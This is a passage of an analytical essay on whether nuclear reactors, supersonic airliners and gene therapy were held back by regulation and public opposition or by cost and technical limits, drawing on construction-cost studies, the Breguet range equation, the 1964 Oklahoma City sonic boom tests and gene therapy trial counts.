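The Energy Information Administration followed 75 reactors through construction. Their total cost, in 1982 dollars, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for those begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. Three quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials and equipment, and the rest came from financing charges and rising prices during construction. Faster paperwork would therefore not have saved the industry unless it also reduced the amount of work.

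The agency then tried to find out why reactors needed so much more work. With other factors held constant, costs rose by about 9% for each year that a utility delayed starting construction. The agency interpreted this as the effect of new regulations, minus any savings from what the industry had learned. But the regression used a date instead of a count of regulations, because every such count rose steadily with time. The 9% would therefore also include the effect of anything else that got steadily worse over those years.

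The agency found another effect that regulation alone can't easily explain. Utilities that managed construction themselves built reactors about 35% more cheaply than those that hired an outside manager, under the same federal rules. Experience lowered costs only for the utilities that managed their own construction. The agency admitted that its data could not separate the cost of new rules from the cost of poor management, and said the importance of this distinction "cannot be overemphasized".

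*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), is the most detailed later study. They began with the construction costs of 107 American reactors, excluding interest. The cost per kilowatt rose 2.15-fold with each doubling of total capacity, a learning rate of −115%, whereas Wright's law predicts that costs fall. An average across designs might have hidden progress within individual designs, so they looked separately at the four most widely built standard designs. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

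Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase in the cost of building a Westinghouse four-loop reactor between 1976 and 1987, according to a comparison of 61 budget items. These costs cover work that supports construction without becoming part of the plant, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Since the reactor design was nominally the same in both years, better physics or core design would have done little to prevent most of the increase.

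To get closer to causes, they modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside in an accident. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by about 40% and the amount of concrete by about 50%, which caused most of the increase in the building's cost over that period. Productivity was falling in construction generally, but five to six times more slowly. After 1987 the cost rose mainly because Westinghouse adopted a new design with passive cooling, which needs less action from operators in an emergency. The design needed a much thicker steel shell.

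Safety requirements account for about a third of the increase in the building's direct cost between 1976 and 2017, by their estimate. The building's direct cost was only 3–4% of the total, though people quote that third as if it applied to the entire plant. The estimate counts interference with work on the site by inspectors and other safety staff. It excludes design changes made for several reasons including safety, and a decline in morale that the new rules may well have worsened.

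### How a rule becomes an engineering cost

A builder's accounts don't list regulation separately, so the costs it causes appear under other headings. If a regulator decides that backup cables must be further from the main ones after a half-built plant has installed both, the builder records the redrawn plans as engineering and the work of removing and relaying the cable as labour. Measured productivity falls because electricians work more hours to install the same amount of cable. The delay also raises indirect costs, since supervisors and site offices stay for extra months, and the loan runs for longer. A statistician who later breaks down the total would find poor productivity and high overheads, and could easily conclude that the contractor was incompetent.

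Federal cost analysts described much the same process in 1988. Eash-Gates and colleagues quote them attributing the rise in indirect costs to the spread of safety rules, builders' reactions to those rules, constant redesign, rework, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the poor morale that all of this caused.

The opposite error is to blame regulation for costs that had other causes. Some of the rebuilding in the early 1970s, at Indian Point and Surry for example, was partly due to poor original designs. In a survey at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of bad organisation. Missing tools and materials alone accounted for 27% of the lost time, which is hard to blame on safety regulation.

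A cost imposed by regulation may still be unavoidable. The Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* points out that some regulations responded to real events, such as the 1975 fire that burned through cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. This is a notable concession from an institute that generally favours less regulation. If a reactor needs certain equipment to be acceptably safe, dropping the rule that requires it would save the utility money but put people living nearby at greater risk. The cost of that equipment should count as part of the cost of the technology, and only regulatory costs beyond it should be called social blockage. Nobody has a good estimate of how regulatory costs divide between the two.

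### Did regulation raise costs tenfold?

Lang got the tenfold figure by extending the early learning rates to 2015 and assuming that regulation caused the whole difference between projected and actual costs.

Builders' recorded spending doesn't support a number that large. Excluding financing, reactors begun in 1974–75 cost 3.8 times as much as those begun in 1966–67, so regulation could have multiplied costs by 3.8 over those years if it caused the entire increase. The Energy Information Administration's estimate of 9% a year implies a doubling over eight years. Komanoff gives a sixfold real increase between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, but that figure includes financing and starts from reported costs that the turnkey deals had pushed down.

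A defender of the tenfold claim can fairly reply that costs should have been falling. Planners of new reactors commonly assume that costs fall 6% each time capacity doubles. American capacity doubled about five times between 1967 and 1976, so at that rate costs would have fallen by 28%. Measured from that lower level, costs rose about fivefold from all causes combined. For the increase to be tenfold by the mid-1970s, costs would otherwise have had to fall by more than 60% in eight years. A doubling due to regulation looks well supported and a larger increase is plausible, but a tenfold increase would require decades of rapid learning that the American industry never showed.

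### What happened in other countries

France ordered reactors in large batches from one manufacturer for one state-owned utility. According to *Nuclear Power* (Komanoff, 2026), the real cost per kilowatt of France's 58 reactors rose by 3–4% a year, even though building identical units saved a good deal. At that rate, costs rise by about a third in eight years. American costs nearly quadrupled in the same length of time, so most of the American increase had no equivalent in France.

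Researchers disagree about how much French reactor costs rose. Arnulf Grubler's 2010 study called the French programme a case of "negative learning by doing", because later reactors cost more than earlier ones. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque replied in 2015, using costs that the French national auditor had since published, and found a milder increase. Pielke writes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that costs rose only modestly within France's 900-megawatt series and jumped when the country moved to more complex designs. This fits both findings, because repeating a design can save money even while new designs raise the average cost.

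The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* reads the French record differently. It argues that if costs rose even in a standardised, state-run programme, a lack of standardisation can't be the main American problem, and regulation is the obvious explanation. That argument has some force, but it also has to fit the countries where costs held steady or fell.

South Korea is the best known of these. Its costs fell from $3,527 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, then rose slightly for a larger model, according to figures in AEI's edition of Pielke's essay. Japan built its reactors in about four years on average. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a 2016 study by Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, covers 349 reactors in seven countries, including South Korea and Japan. It found much milder cost increases elsewhere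 than in the United States after Three Mile Island.

In 2017, Jonathan Koomey and two co-authors, including Grubler, objected that the study's cost measure hid the true expense of construction and that early demonstration reactors distorted the trends. A tiny, very expensive prototype does make any later plant look like progress. Eash-Gates and colleagues also note that hardly anyone outside the industry has verified costs from China, Japan or South Korea. Construction times are easier to check, and all three countries have built faster than the world median since 1990.

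China is now the most important comparison because it is still building reactors. Shangwei Liu and colleagues report in a 2025 *Nature* article that the country has brought its construction costs under control. Recent projects in Finland, France and Britain have run far over budget.

Like the contrast between France, Germany and Italy, these differences rule out a technical ceiling, but they are weaker evidence about regulation. South Korea and China differ from America in wages, ownership, the steadiness of their orders and the power of local objectors, as well as in their safety rules. A comparison within the United States avoids some of this problem, since federal safety rules apply everywhere. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in areas with greener attitudes and policies. This fits the idea that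 local opposition raised costs, but the study had small samples and no direct measure of opposition, and it describes its evidence as only suggestive.

### The reforms of 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear power. One required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. Electricity demand was also growing again, partly because of data centres for AI. Two of the conditions that stopped reactor orders in the 1970s had begun to reverse at the same time.

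As of late 2026 there is no evidence on whether the new rules will make large reactors cheaper, because such reactors take many years to build and nobody has finished one under those rules. After the latest American reactors had opened, the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* counted more than 60 reactors under construction worldwide and none in the United States.

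Those latest reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, explain much of the hesitation. They opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and more than $16 billion over the estimate, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Outlook*. Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* reports that Georgia's customers are still paying for them as states consider new reactors. Faster licensing would address only part of the problem, because crews at Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume.

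There is some reason to hope that new reactors will cost less. Vogtle's second new reactor took half as long to build as the first. In September 2026, Komanoff, who now supports building more reactors, and James Boucher forecast that new ones will cost an average of $8,200 per kilowatt or less before interest, half of what Vogtle cost. They put the chance of another plant as expensive as Vogtle below 2%. However, they rely on costs from the 1980s and blame Vogtle's on an unusually bad manager. Since the estimates of the 1970s proved too low, it is hard to trust this forecast until a new plant is finished.

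### The verdict at the end of 1978

A forecaster writing in December 1978 could have been confident that there was no technical ceiling, because reactors worked, and that the official forecast was unreachable. The forecaster could also have been confident that orders had collapsed because reactors had become too expensive and utilities needed fewer power plants of any kind, and that some of the cost increase was specific to nuclear power. Changing rules had been a major reason for that part since about 1970, and organised opponents were behind some of the changes.

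The forecaster could also have roughly estimated how much the rules added to costs. In 1974 the AEC estimated that safety and environmental changes ordered between 1971 and 1973 had added about $90 per kilowatt to the cost of a new plant. Utilities' cost estimates for new plants were then rising by $75 to $150 per kilowatt a year, so the changes accounted for between 30% and 60% of two years' increase. That share excludes the cost of delay and rework, which nobody had measured well.

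The best verdict was therefore that nuclear power had hit an economic limit, which social pressure had done a lot to create and a slump in demand had made worse. Relaxing the rules in 1978 would probably have produced few orders straight away, because utilities had too much capacity on the way and were also buying few coal plants. Social blockage explained only a small share of the stall in the short run, but that share would grow if demand recovered while the rules and costs stayed the same.

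It was harder to say whether the slump would last. Montgomery and Quirk declined to guess, pointing out that orders for heavy equipment always come in waves. But a forecaster should have leaned towards a long stall. Real costs had been rising for a decade with no sign of slowing, despite repeated promises that they were about to stabilise. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1979 would also have faced nine or more years of construction under rules that nobody could predict.

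## Were supersonic airliners stopped by bans or by fuel costs?

Supersonic airliners faced both a US ban and high fuel use, so the ban does not necessarily make them an easier case than reactors. Since April 1973, civil aircraft have needed special permission to fly faster than sound over American territory. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that cruised at twice the speed of sound, entered service in 1976. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and would have done so without the ban. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, ever bought it, and no airline has flown passengers at supersonic speed since they retired it in 2003.

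### Shock waves cause both the noise and the drag

An aircraft pushes on the air around it, creating pressure waves that travel outward at the speed of sound. An aircraft flying faster than that outruns these waves, and the air piles up into shock waves, where the pressure jumps almost instantly. According to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration's proposal to replace the ban, shock waves from different parts of the aircraft merge as they travel until two remain, one at the nose and one at the tail. People underneath hear a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The aircraft produces the boom for as long as it stays supersonic, so a coast-to-coast flight would expose a strip tens of miles wide across the whole country.

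Making shock waves takes energy, which the engines have to supply. The extra resistance is called wave drag, and careful design can reduce it but not remove it. Wave drag lowers the lift-to-drag ratio, the weight an aircraft can hold up for each unit of drag. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* gives a ratio of no more than about 9 for supersonic aircraft, compared with about 20 for subsonic ones.

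### How far speed makes up for drag

In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the thrust an aircraft needs is its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. Specific fuel consumption is the fuel an engine burns each hour for each unit of thrust. The aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel and so needs less thrust later in the flight, which is where the logarithm below comes from. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the result, known as the Breguet range equation:

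range = (speed / specific fuel consumption) × (lift / drag) × ln(initial weight / final weight)

The table applies it to Concorde and to the Boeing 747-400, a later and slightly more economical version of the jumbo jet Concorde competed with. The lift-to-drag ratios are the panel's figures for each class of aircraft.

| | Concorde | Boeing 747-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (miles per hour) | 1,354 | 570 |
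| Fuel consumption (lb per hour per lb of thrust) | 1.195 | 0.605 |
| Speed / fuel consumption (miles) | 1,133 | 942 |
| Lift / drag | 9 | 20 |
| Product of the two rows above (miles) | 10,200 | 18,800 |
| Share of take-off weight burned over 3,450 miles | 29% | 17% |

For the same thrust, Concorde's engines burned twice as much fuel per hour as the 747's, but Concorde flew 2.4 times as far in that hour. Its speed therefore more than made up for its engines' higher fuel consumption, but not for its drag as well. At the 747's speed, with its own drag and fuel consumption, Concorde would have flown 23% as far as the 747 on the same share of its weight in fuel. Its actual speed raised that to 54%. Commonly quoted lift-to-drag ratios are lower, about 7 for Concorde and 17 for the 747, and would reduce the 54% to 50%.

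The gap per passenger is wider. Concorde weighed about 185 tonnes at take-off and carried 100 people, while a 747-400 weighs about 397 tonnes and carries around 400, so Concorde weighed nearly twice as much per passenger. It also burned a larger share of that weight as fuel, so it used a little over three times as much fuel per passenger as the 747. A NASA technical memorandum gives a range of three to seven times, depending on the subsonic aircraft chosen for comparison. The simple calculation is probably low because it ignores the climb and assumes that the 747 takes off fully loaded for a trip it could fly much lighter.

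Concorde flew about as far on a given amount of fuel at Mach 0.93 (93% of the speed of sound) as at Mach 2, according to a post in *Posts about: "Fuel Burn"*, an archive from an aviation forum. An airline that obeyed the ban on supersonic flight over land by slowing down would therefore have had much the same fuel bill, while a 747 could have offered passengers a similar service for less.

### From Oklahoma City to the ban

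The American government began planning a supersonic airliner in 1963 and expected it to fly over land. In 1964 Time's *Aviation Boom Town* reported that such aircraft would start crisscrossing the country in the early 1970s. People already disagreed about whether the public would tolerate the noise. Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms* quotes a New York Times article from that January, which said the FAA was convinced the booms would "not be prohibitive" and that other experts disagreed.

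To find out how people would react to sonic booms, the FAA had military jets fly over Oklahoma City about eight times a day from February to July 1964, producing 1,253 booms. Interviewers questioned almost 3,000 residents three times, presenting the survey as a general one about life in the area. Borsky (1965) reported the results in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*.

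| 1964 | Typical boom (lb per square foot) | Seriously annoyed | Could not accept eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | 1.13 | 37% | under 10% |
| April to June | 1.23 | 44% | 19% |
| June to July | 1.60 | 56% | 27% |

Borsky concluded that the "overwhelming majority" could learn to live with the booms. That was generous, given that the share of people who could not accept them nearly trebled in six months. The test conditions were also more favourable than real service would have been, since nearly a third of residents had personal or family ties to aviation and there were no booms at night. In an official commentary printed with Borsky's report, the heads of the government's boom committee and its supersonic programme gave the American aircraft's design limit as 1.5 pounds per square foot when cruising over populated areas. That is close to the level used in the last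 and least popular phase of the test.

People's tolerance of the booms depended partly on their beliefs. Over 40% of residents thought the booms had damaged their homes, although instruments in test houses recorded no significant damage. Among people who thought the aircraft essential, the local booms necessary and the damage imaginary, 92% could accept eight booms a day by the end of the tests, compared with 57% of those who believed the opposite. A better publicity campaign might have persuaded some of the second group, but the booms would have been just as loud, and noise that wakes people up is a real harm even if the airline doesn't bear it. As with reactor safety, only restrictions that go beyond what such harms justify should count as pure blockage.

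Boeing won the competition to build the American aircraft, the 2707, with a design whose wings swung back for high speed, but its engineers later abandoned the swing wing because it was too heavy. The project ended in March 1971, when the Senate voted 51–46 against further funding. Withdrawn public funding is a social blockage by the definition used here. But the government had been paying most of the development costs, and Boeing did not continue with private money, which suggests that investors doubted the aircraft would be profitable. NASA's memorandum attributes the cancellation to hostility to technology, environmental concern and rising fuel costs. Rising fuel prices are a poor explanation, because the large jump in oil prices came more than two years after the vote.

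Concorde survived because the British and French governments kept paying for it. According to PBS, early successes led to projections of a fleet of 250. PBS says sentiment turned during an international sales tour, as people learned about its sonic booms. Airlines had taken out more than 70 options, which were cheap reservations they could cancel. On 31 January 1973 Pan Am and TWA, the leading American transatlantic airlines, cancelled theirs, and most other airlines followed.

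The FAA issued the overland ban about two months later. According to its 2026 proposal, the agency's reasons were that researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited to enforce one. The agency therefore prohibited supersonic speeds instead of setting a noise limit.

### Had the airlines already priced in the ban?

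The airlines cancelled before the ban took effect, but it may still have influenced their decisions. The FAA had proposed it in April 1970, so any airline planning its fleet in 1972 would have expected it. Several European countries were also restricting supersonic flight over land.

The airlines that cancelled their Concorde options had very likely taken an American overland ban into account. Pan Am's routes were the least affected, because it was an international carrier with no network inside the mainland United States. It cancelled because Concorde, it said, had a shorter range, a smaller payload and higher operating costs than the new wide-bodied jets, and would need much higher fares. Those objections would have applied without the ban. United, American and Eastern flew mostly over land, so for them the expected ban was probably enough reason to cancel on its own.

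The oil crisis didn't cause the cancellations either, since it began after them, in October 1973. Before then, fuel was cheap enough that an airline could afford to burn much more of it. Suppose fuel makes up 12% of a subsonic airline's costs. An aircraft that needs three times as much fuel, with everything else equal, costs 24% more to run. If the price of fuel then doubles, the gap grows to 43%. So at the start of 1973, fuel alone might not have ruled out a premium service. Concorde's small capacity hurt it more, because its crew, maintenance and purchase costs were spread over 100 seats instead of nearly 400. Its small payload was partly a fuel problem too, because fuel took up so much of the weight it could lift.

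### Oceans, the Soviet Union and the air forces

Ocean routes were exempt from the ban, so they give some idea of how Concorde would have sold without it. The North Atlantic was the best long-distance market in the world, with many business travellers and few people below to disturb. Yet only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and no airline bought one without government help.

Limited range was part of the reason. Concorde could carry 100 passengers up to 3,000 nautical miles (3,450 miles), about the distance from London to New York, according to the National Research Council's *U.S. Supersonic Commercial Aircraft* (1997). San Francisco to Tokyo is one and a half times as far, so Concorde could not cross the Pacific, where saving time would have been worth most, without stopping to refuel. The essay *Concorde An Engineering Failure* attributes the limited range to a lack of engine power,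 and notes that flights from Washington could not carry a full load of passengers.

Ocean routes are an imperfect test because noise restrictions and overland bans affected them too. New York's airport authority kept Concorde out until late 1977 because of its take-off noise. A manufacturer that loses its overland market must also recover its development costs from fewer aircraft, which makes each one more expensive for the remaining routes. But this can't explain Concorde's poor sales, because the British and French governments wrote off most of the development costs.

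The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, first flew two months before Concorde. No protest movement or independent legislature stood in its way, and it flew over land. Aeroflot, the state airline, began a passenger service between Moscow and Alma-Ata in November 1977 and stopped it the next June, after 55 flights. If opposition had been the main obstacle to supersonic travel, it should have succeeded in the Soviet Union. The comparison is limited, though, because the Tu-144 was unreliable and few Soviet travellers could have paid for speed. One Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in June 1973 and another on a test flight in May 1978. Its failure shows that political permission was not enough, but it doesn't show whether a reliable aircraft in a rich country would have made money.

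Air forces have flown supersonic aircraft continuously since the 1950s, and the American ban covers only civil aircraft, so there was no technical ceiling on supersonic flight itself. But most fighters exceed the speed of sound only in short bursts, by burning extra fuel in the exhaust, so they are a poor guide to the cost of cruising for three hours with passengers. Military transport planes are better evidence, because air forces cared less about fuel than any airline and still never built a supersonic transport. The US Air Force also retired its supersonic B-58 bomber in 1970 and kept the older, subsonic B-52, partly because the B-58 was so expensive to run and partly because Soviet missiles had made high-altitude bombing dangerous.

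### Did the ban prevent a smaller aircraft that would have paid?

The evidence above concerns large aircraft, but the best argument against the ban concerns small ones. Business jet buyers already pay far more per seat than airline passengers, and many of them would pay even more to save two hours. A small, light aircraft also makes a weaker boom. In 2001 a committee of the National Academies found that most of the technology for a supersonic business jet was already available. An airliner able to fly supersonically over land still needed improvements of about 10% in each of lift-to-drag ratio, fuel consumption, empty weight and engine thrust-to-weight ratio. The largest designs needed about 15% in each.

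The FAA banned supersonic speed rather than noise, so an aircraft whose boom never reached the ground was as illegal as one that shook windows. A company could get permission for test flights but could not sell an aircraft for routine supersonic flight over the United States, the world's largest market for business jets. For half a century, companies therefore had little commercial incentive to make supersonic flight quieter. Without the ban, they might have built small supersonic jets first and used the revenue to develop better engines and wings, which larger aircraft could have used later.

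This is plausible, but a business jet could legally have crossed the Atlantic at supersonic speed at any time since 1973, and no manufacturer has brought one to market. Kharina, MacDonald and Rutherford (2018), in *Environmental performance of emerging supersonic transport aircraft*, described three American start-ups that planned to have supersonic aircraft in service by the mid-2020s. None did. One, Aerion, designed a business jet but closed in 2021 when it could not raise the money to build it. Investors may have stayed away because of the ban, or because a new supersonic aircraft costs billions to develop for a small number of buyers. The ban probably delayed small supersonic aircraft, but nobody can show that they would have made money.

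### Lifting the ban

A better test is now under way, as the U.S. moves to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the ban with a noise standard. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). The order calls for final noise standards by June 2027. Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026) reported that the House had also passed a repeal bill, and in August Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) described the bill as still under consideration.

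The proposal would repeal the ban only for flights that keep the boom's pressure on the ground below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a tenth of the mildest average in Oklahoma City. In practice, aircraft would have to rely on an effect called Mach cutoff, which Boom Supersonic demonstrated with its small XB-1 test aircraft on 10 February 2025. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so a boom bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the boom turns back before it reaches the ground. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second at sea level and 295 at cruising height, so in still air the limit is 340/295, or about Mach 1.15.

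That is only about a third faster than a 747. Drag is also high at that speed, because the drag coefficient peaks around Mach 1 and does not begin to fall until about Mach 1.2. Favourable winds and temperatures allow somewhat higher speeds, but nothing near Concorde's Mach 2.

NASA's X-59 tests a different solution, a long, thin shape meant to stop the shock waves from merging so that people hear a soft thump. It first flew in October 2025 and passed the speed of sound on 5 June 2026, though Hatfield (2026), in *NASA’s X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, reported that booms from an accompanying fighter drowned out any noise it made. A week later it reached its target speed and altitude, according to Cameron (2026), in *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*. It is designed to cruise at Mach 1.4 at about 55,000 feet. NASA plans to fly it over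 several American communities and ask residents what they think, much as the FAA did in 1964. For now the FAA would not allow these low booms above the 0.11 limit, because it wants more research first. It expects no international standard for them until 2031.

Neither aircraft carries passengers or has changed the cost of fuel. If the ban was the main obstacle, its repeal should lead to certified aircraft and firm orders within a decade or so. The FAA does not expect the new rule alone to lead to any applications for aircraft certification, because it has not yet written the noise standards for take-off and landing. United and American Airlines agreed to buy aircraft from Boom in 2021 and 2022, while the ban was still in force. Those deals were conditional, and the options airlines took on Concorde show that such commitments may not lead to sales.

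### What a forecaster could have concluded in December 1973

By the end of 1973, Congress had stopped the American aircraft, Pan Am and TWA had turned Concorde down, the ban was law, and an oil embargo had begun. The Tu-144's brief service and Concorde's years on the Atlantic were still to come. But a forecaster could already use the range equation, which was decades old, and Concorde's performance, which was public. Pan Am had also attributed its decision to costs that applied over the ocean as much as over land.

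An economic limit is therefore the best explanation for why airliners of Concorde's size failed to spread. The limit rested on physics, because cheaper manufacturing could not reduce wave drag. The ban was a second obstacle, and it alone was enough to close the American domestic market. Repealing it in 1974 would have led to few extra sales because the economic limit would have remained, so the blocked share was close to zero. That share could have grown later if engineers had cut drag and fuel consumption enough to make overland flights worth selling.

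A sensible forecaster would have predicted that two governments would keep a handful of Concordes flying on ocean routes, and that no successor would appear for at least twenty years. The forecaster should have been much less sure about supersonic business jets, because their buyers could have afforded the fuel and the rule gave manufacturers almost no reason to find out whether a small aircraft could be quiet enough.

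## Was gene therapy held back by caution or by poor delivery of genes?

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, often a working copy of a gene that the patient inherited in a faulty form. Doctors began the first treatment in 1990. In 1999 a teenager died in a trial, and regulators in Europe and the United States approved no gene therapy until 2012. The death alone probably doesn't explain the delay, because the treatments had not been working before it, for reasons a government panel had explained in 1995.

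### Getting a gene into a cell

DNA alone rarely gets into cells, but viruses enter them easily. Researchers therefore remove some of a virus's genes and add the gene the patient needs, which turns the virus into a carrier, or *vector*. They can inject the vector into the patient, or take cells out, treat them in a laboratory and put them back. The most common vectors in the 1990s were retroviruses and adenoviruses. A retrovirus inserts the new gene into a chromosome, so the cell passes it on when it divides, but the insertion only works in dividing cells. Adenoviruses, some of which cause colds, also enter cells that are not dividing, but the effect usually fades.

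These vectors had three weaknesses. They reached too few cells, which was especially serious in cancer. A tumour large enough to detect has more than a billion cells, so a vector that reached 99% of them would leave more than ten million to grow back. Vectors also provoked the immune system, which could injure the patient while attacking the virus. Finally, retroviruses insert their gene more or less at random. If it lands beside a gene that drives cell growth, it can switch that gene on and start a cancer.

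### Forecasts of billions, and no proven benefit

When trials began, researchers expected gene therapy to treat single-gene diseases in less than a decade, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*. At a hearing in September 1994, the bank analyst Jeffrey Swarz said that gene therapy companies could earn billions of dollars over the next ten years, and he listed "marked successes" in five diseases, including brain cancer and cystic fibrosis (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Gene Therapy*, 1994).

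The first patient, eight-year-old Ashanthi DeSilva, also attended. She had been born without a working gene for adenosine deaminase (ADA), an enzyme the immune system needs. The committee's chairman called her "living proof that a miracle has occurred", but she was still having weekly injections of the enzyme, so nobody could tell how much the new gene was helping. Kenneth Culver, one of her doctors, told the committee that the biggest problem in the field was getting genes into cells.

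The hearing also shows how little opposition there was. The ethicist LeRoy Walters had found 28 policy statements on gene therapy from governments, professional bodies and churches. All of them accepted it for serious disease, provided it did not alter eggs or sperm. Spending on gene therapy by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was on course to rise from $58 million in 1991 to $163 million in 1995. Swarz did complain that talk of price controls on drugs was scaring off investors.

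The director of the NIH then asked a panel of scientists to review the field. The panel reported in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) that doctors had transferred genes into 597 people in trials of more than a dozen diseases. No trial had definitively shown a benefit, and most lacked the controls needed to show one. In five patients with an inherited form of very high cholesterol, cholesterol levels had changed slightly or not at all.

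The panel blamed the vectors. It considered none of them satisfactory and expected "slow and erratic success" until they improved. Retroviruses could get a gene into a large share of blood-forming stem cells in mice, but into 10% or fewer in humans, other primates and dogs. The panel also noted that repeated large doses of retrovirus might, in theory, cause leukaemia.

The panel knew of no case in which gene transfer into an animal's body cells had permanently cured a genetic disease. Rules that protect patients do not apply to mice, so animal research was largely exempt from the caution about human trials. If that caution had been the main obstacle, there should have been many treatments that had cured animals and were waiting for permission to be tried in people.

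Money was not the problem either. Orkin and Motulsky put NIH spending at about $200 million a year and industry's at more than that, and saw no sign that a lack of funds was holding back clinical work. Their panel advised against expanding the special programmes for gene therapy. In *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*, Brown described the hostile reaction from companies, which the panel had accused of using trials to attract investors.

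Researchers had already begun to work around the delivery problem. Galanis and Russell (2001) explain in *Cancer gene therapy clinical trials* that early efforts on inherited diseases showed how hard it was to get genes into enough cells. Many researchers moved to cancer, where this difficulty limited some approaches less. For example, a few altered cells could be used to provoke an immune attack on the rest. Cancer eventually accounted for about two-thirds of all gene therapy trials.

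### The death and the leukaemia cases

Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, which keeps the liver from properly clearing ammonia from the blood. In September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania injected an adenovirus carrying the missing gene into the artery supplying his liver. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died four days later. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, two monkeys had died with similar liver damage in earlier tests.

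The trial also delivered the gene poorly. Doctors had gradually raised the dose to 300 times the lowest level, but only about 1% of liver cells took up the gene, *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* reports. In mice, the same approach had raised the enzyme's activity to 80–90%. Poor delivery and the immune reaction were closely connected, because reaching more cells required more virus, which caused a stronger reaction.

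The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended the trial in January 2000, and several others stopped too. That July an NIH working group published *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), with recommendations on how to review trials and report serious side effects.

The first clear success came in the same year, when French doctors reported treating children with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), who are born without a working immune system. The doctors took out the children's stem cells, added the missing gene with a retrovirus and put the cells back. Poor delivery matters unusually little in this disease because immune cells with the working gene survive and multiply while the others die, so a few corrected cells can rebuild much of the immune system. In the liver, by contrast, if 1% of cells are corrected, the share stays at about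 1%. Gene therapy first worked where reaching many cells mattered least, which suggests that poor delivery was holding it back elsewhere.

By the end of 2002, two of the ten children in the French trial had developed a leukaemia-like illness. The retrovirus had inserted itself near LMO2, a gene that can promote cancer, and switched it on. Five children in the French and British trials eventually developed leukaemia, and one died. A sixth case followed about fifteen years later.

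After the first case, Italy, France, Germany and the United States temporarily halted trials, but Britain did not, because it judged that the benefits far outweighed the risks (Medtech Insight's *Gene therapy fault puts medtech under spotlight*). The first gene therapy for an immune deficiency to win European approval, in 2016, was Strimvelis, which researchers in Milan had developed. That a country that halted trials got there before Britain is evidence that the suspensions were not the deciding factor, but it is weak evidence, since the suspensions were short and Strimvelis treats a different form of SCID.

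### Did research collapse?

Many later accounts describe a collapse. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery* says the field more or less halted after these cases, until a revival many years later. *Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy* reports falls in funding, new trials and industry support. The reported fall in new trials can be checked against *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004), which counts new approvals each year.

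| Year | New trials approved worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 51 |
| 1997 | 79 |
| 1998 | 64 |
| 1999 | 113 |
| 2000 | 94 |
| 2001 | 96 |
| 2002 | 76 |
| 2003 | 53 |

*Source: Edelstein and colleagues.*

After Gelsinger's death, regulators approved more trials in both 2000 and 2001 than in any year before 1999. Approvals then fell by almost half between 2001 and 2003, and the leukaemia cases probably explain some of that. But the first case became public only in the autumn of 2002, too late to explain most of that year's drop, and biotechnology shares had also fallen heavily. The 2003 figure may also be slightly low because the count closed in January 2004.

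The recovery took several years. Using a later version of the same database, Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues found 120 new trials in 2008, slightly above the 1999 peak, then another dip and a record 163 in 2015 (*Gene therapies development*, 2017). The cumulative total had reached 3,900 by March 2023, according to *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (2024), which implies about 215 new trials a year after 2015.

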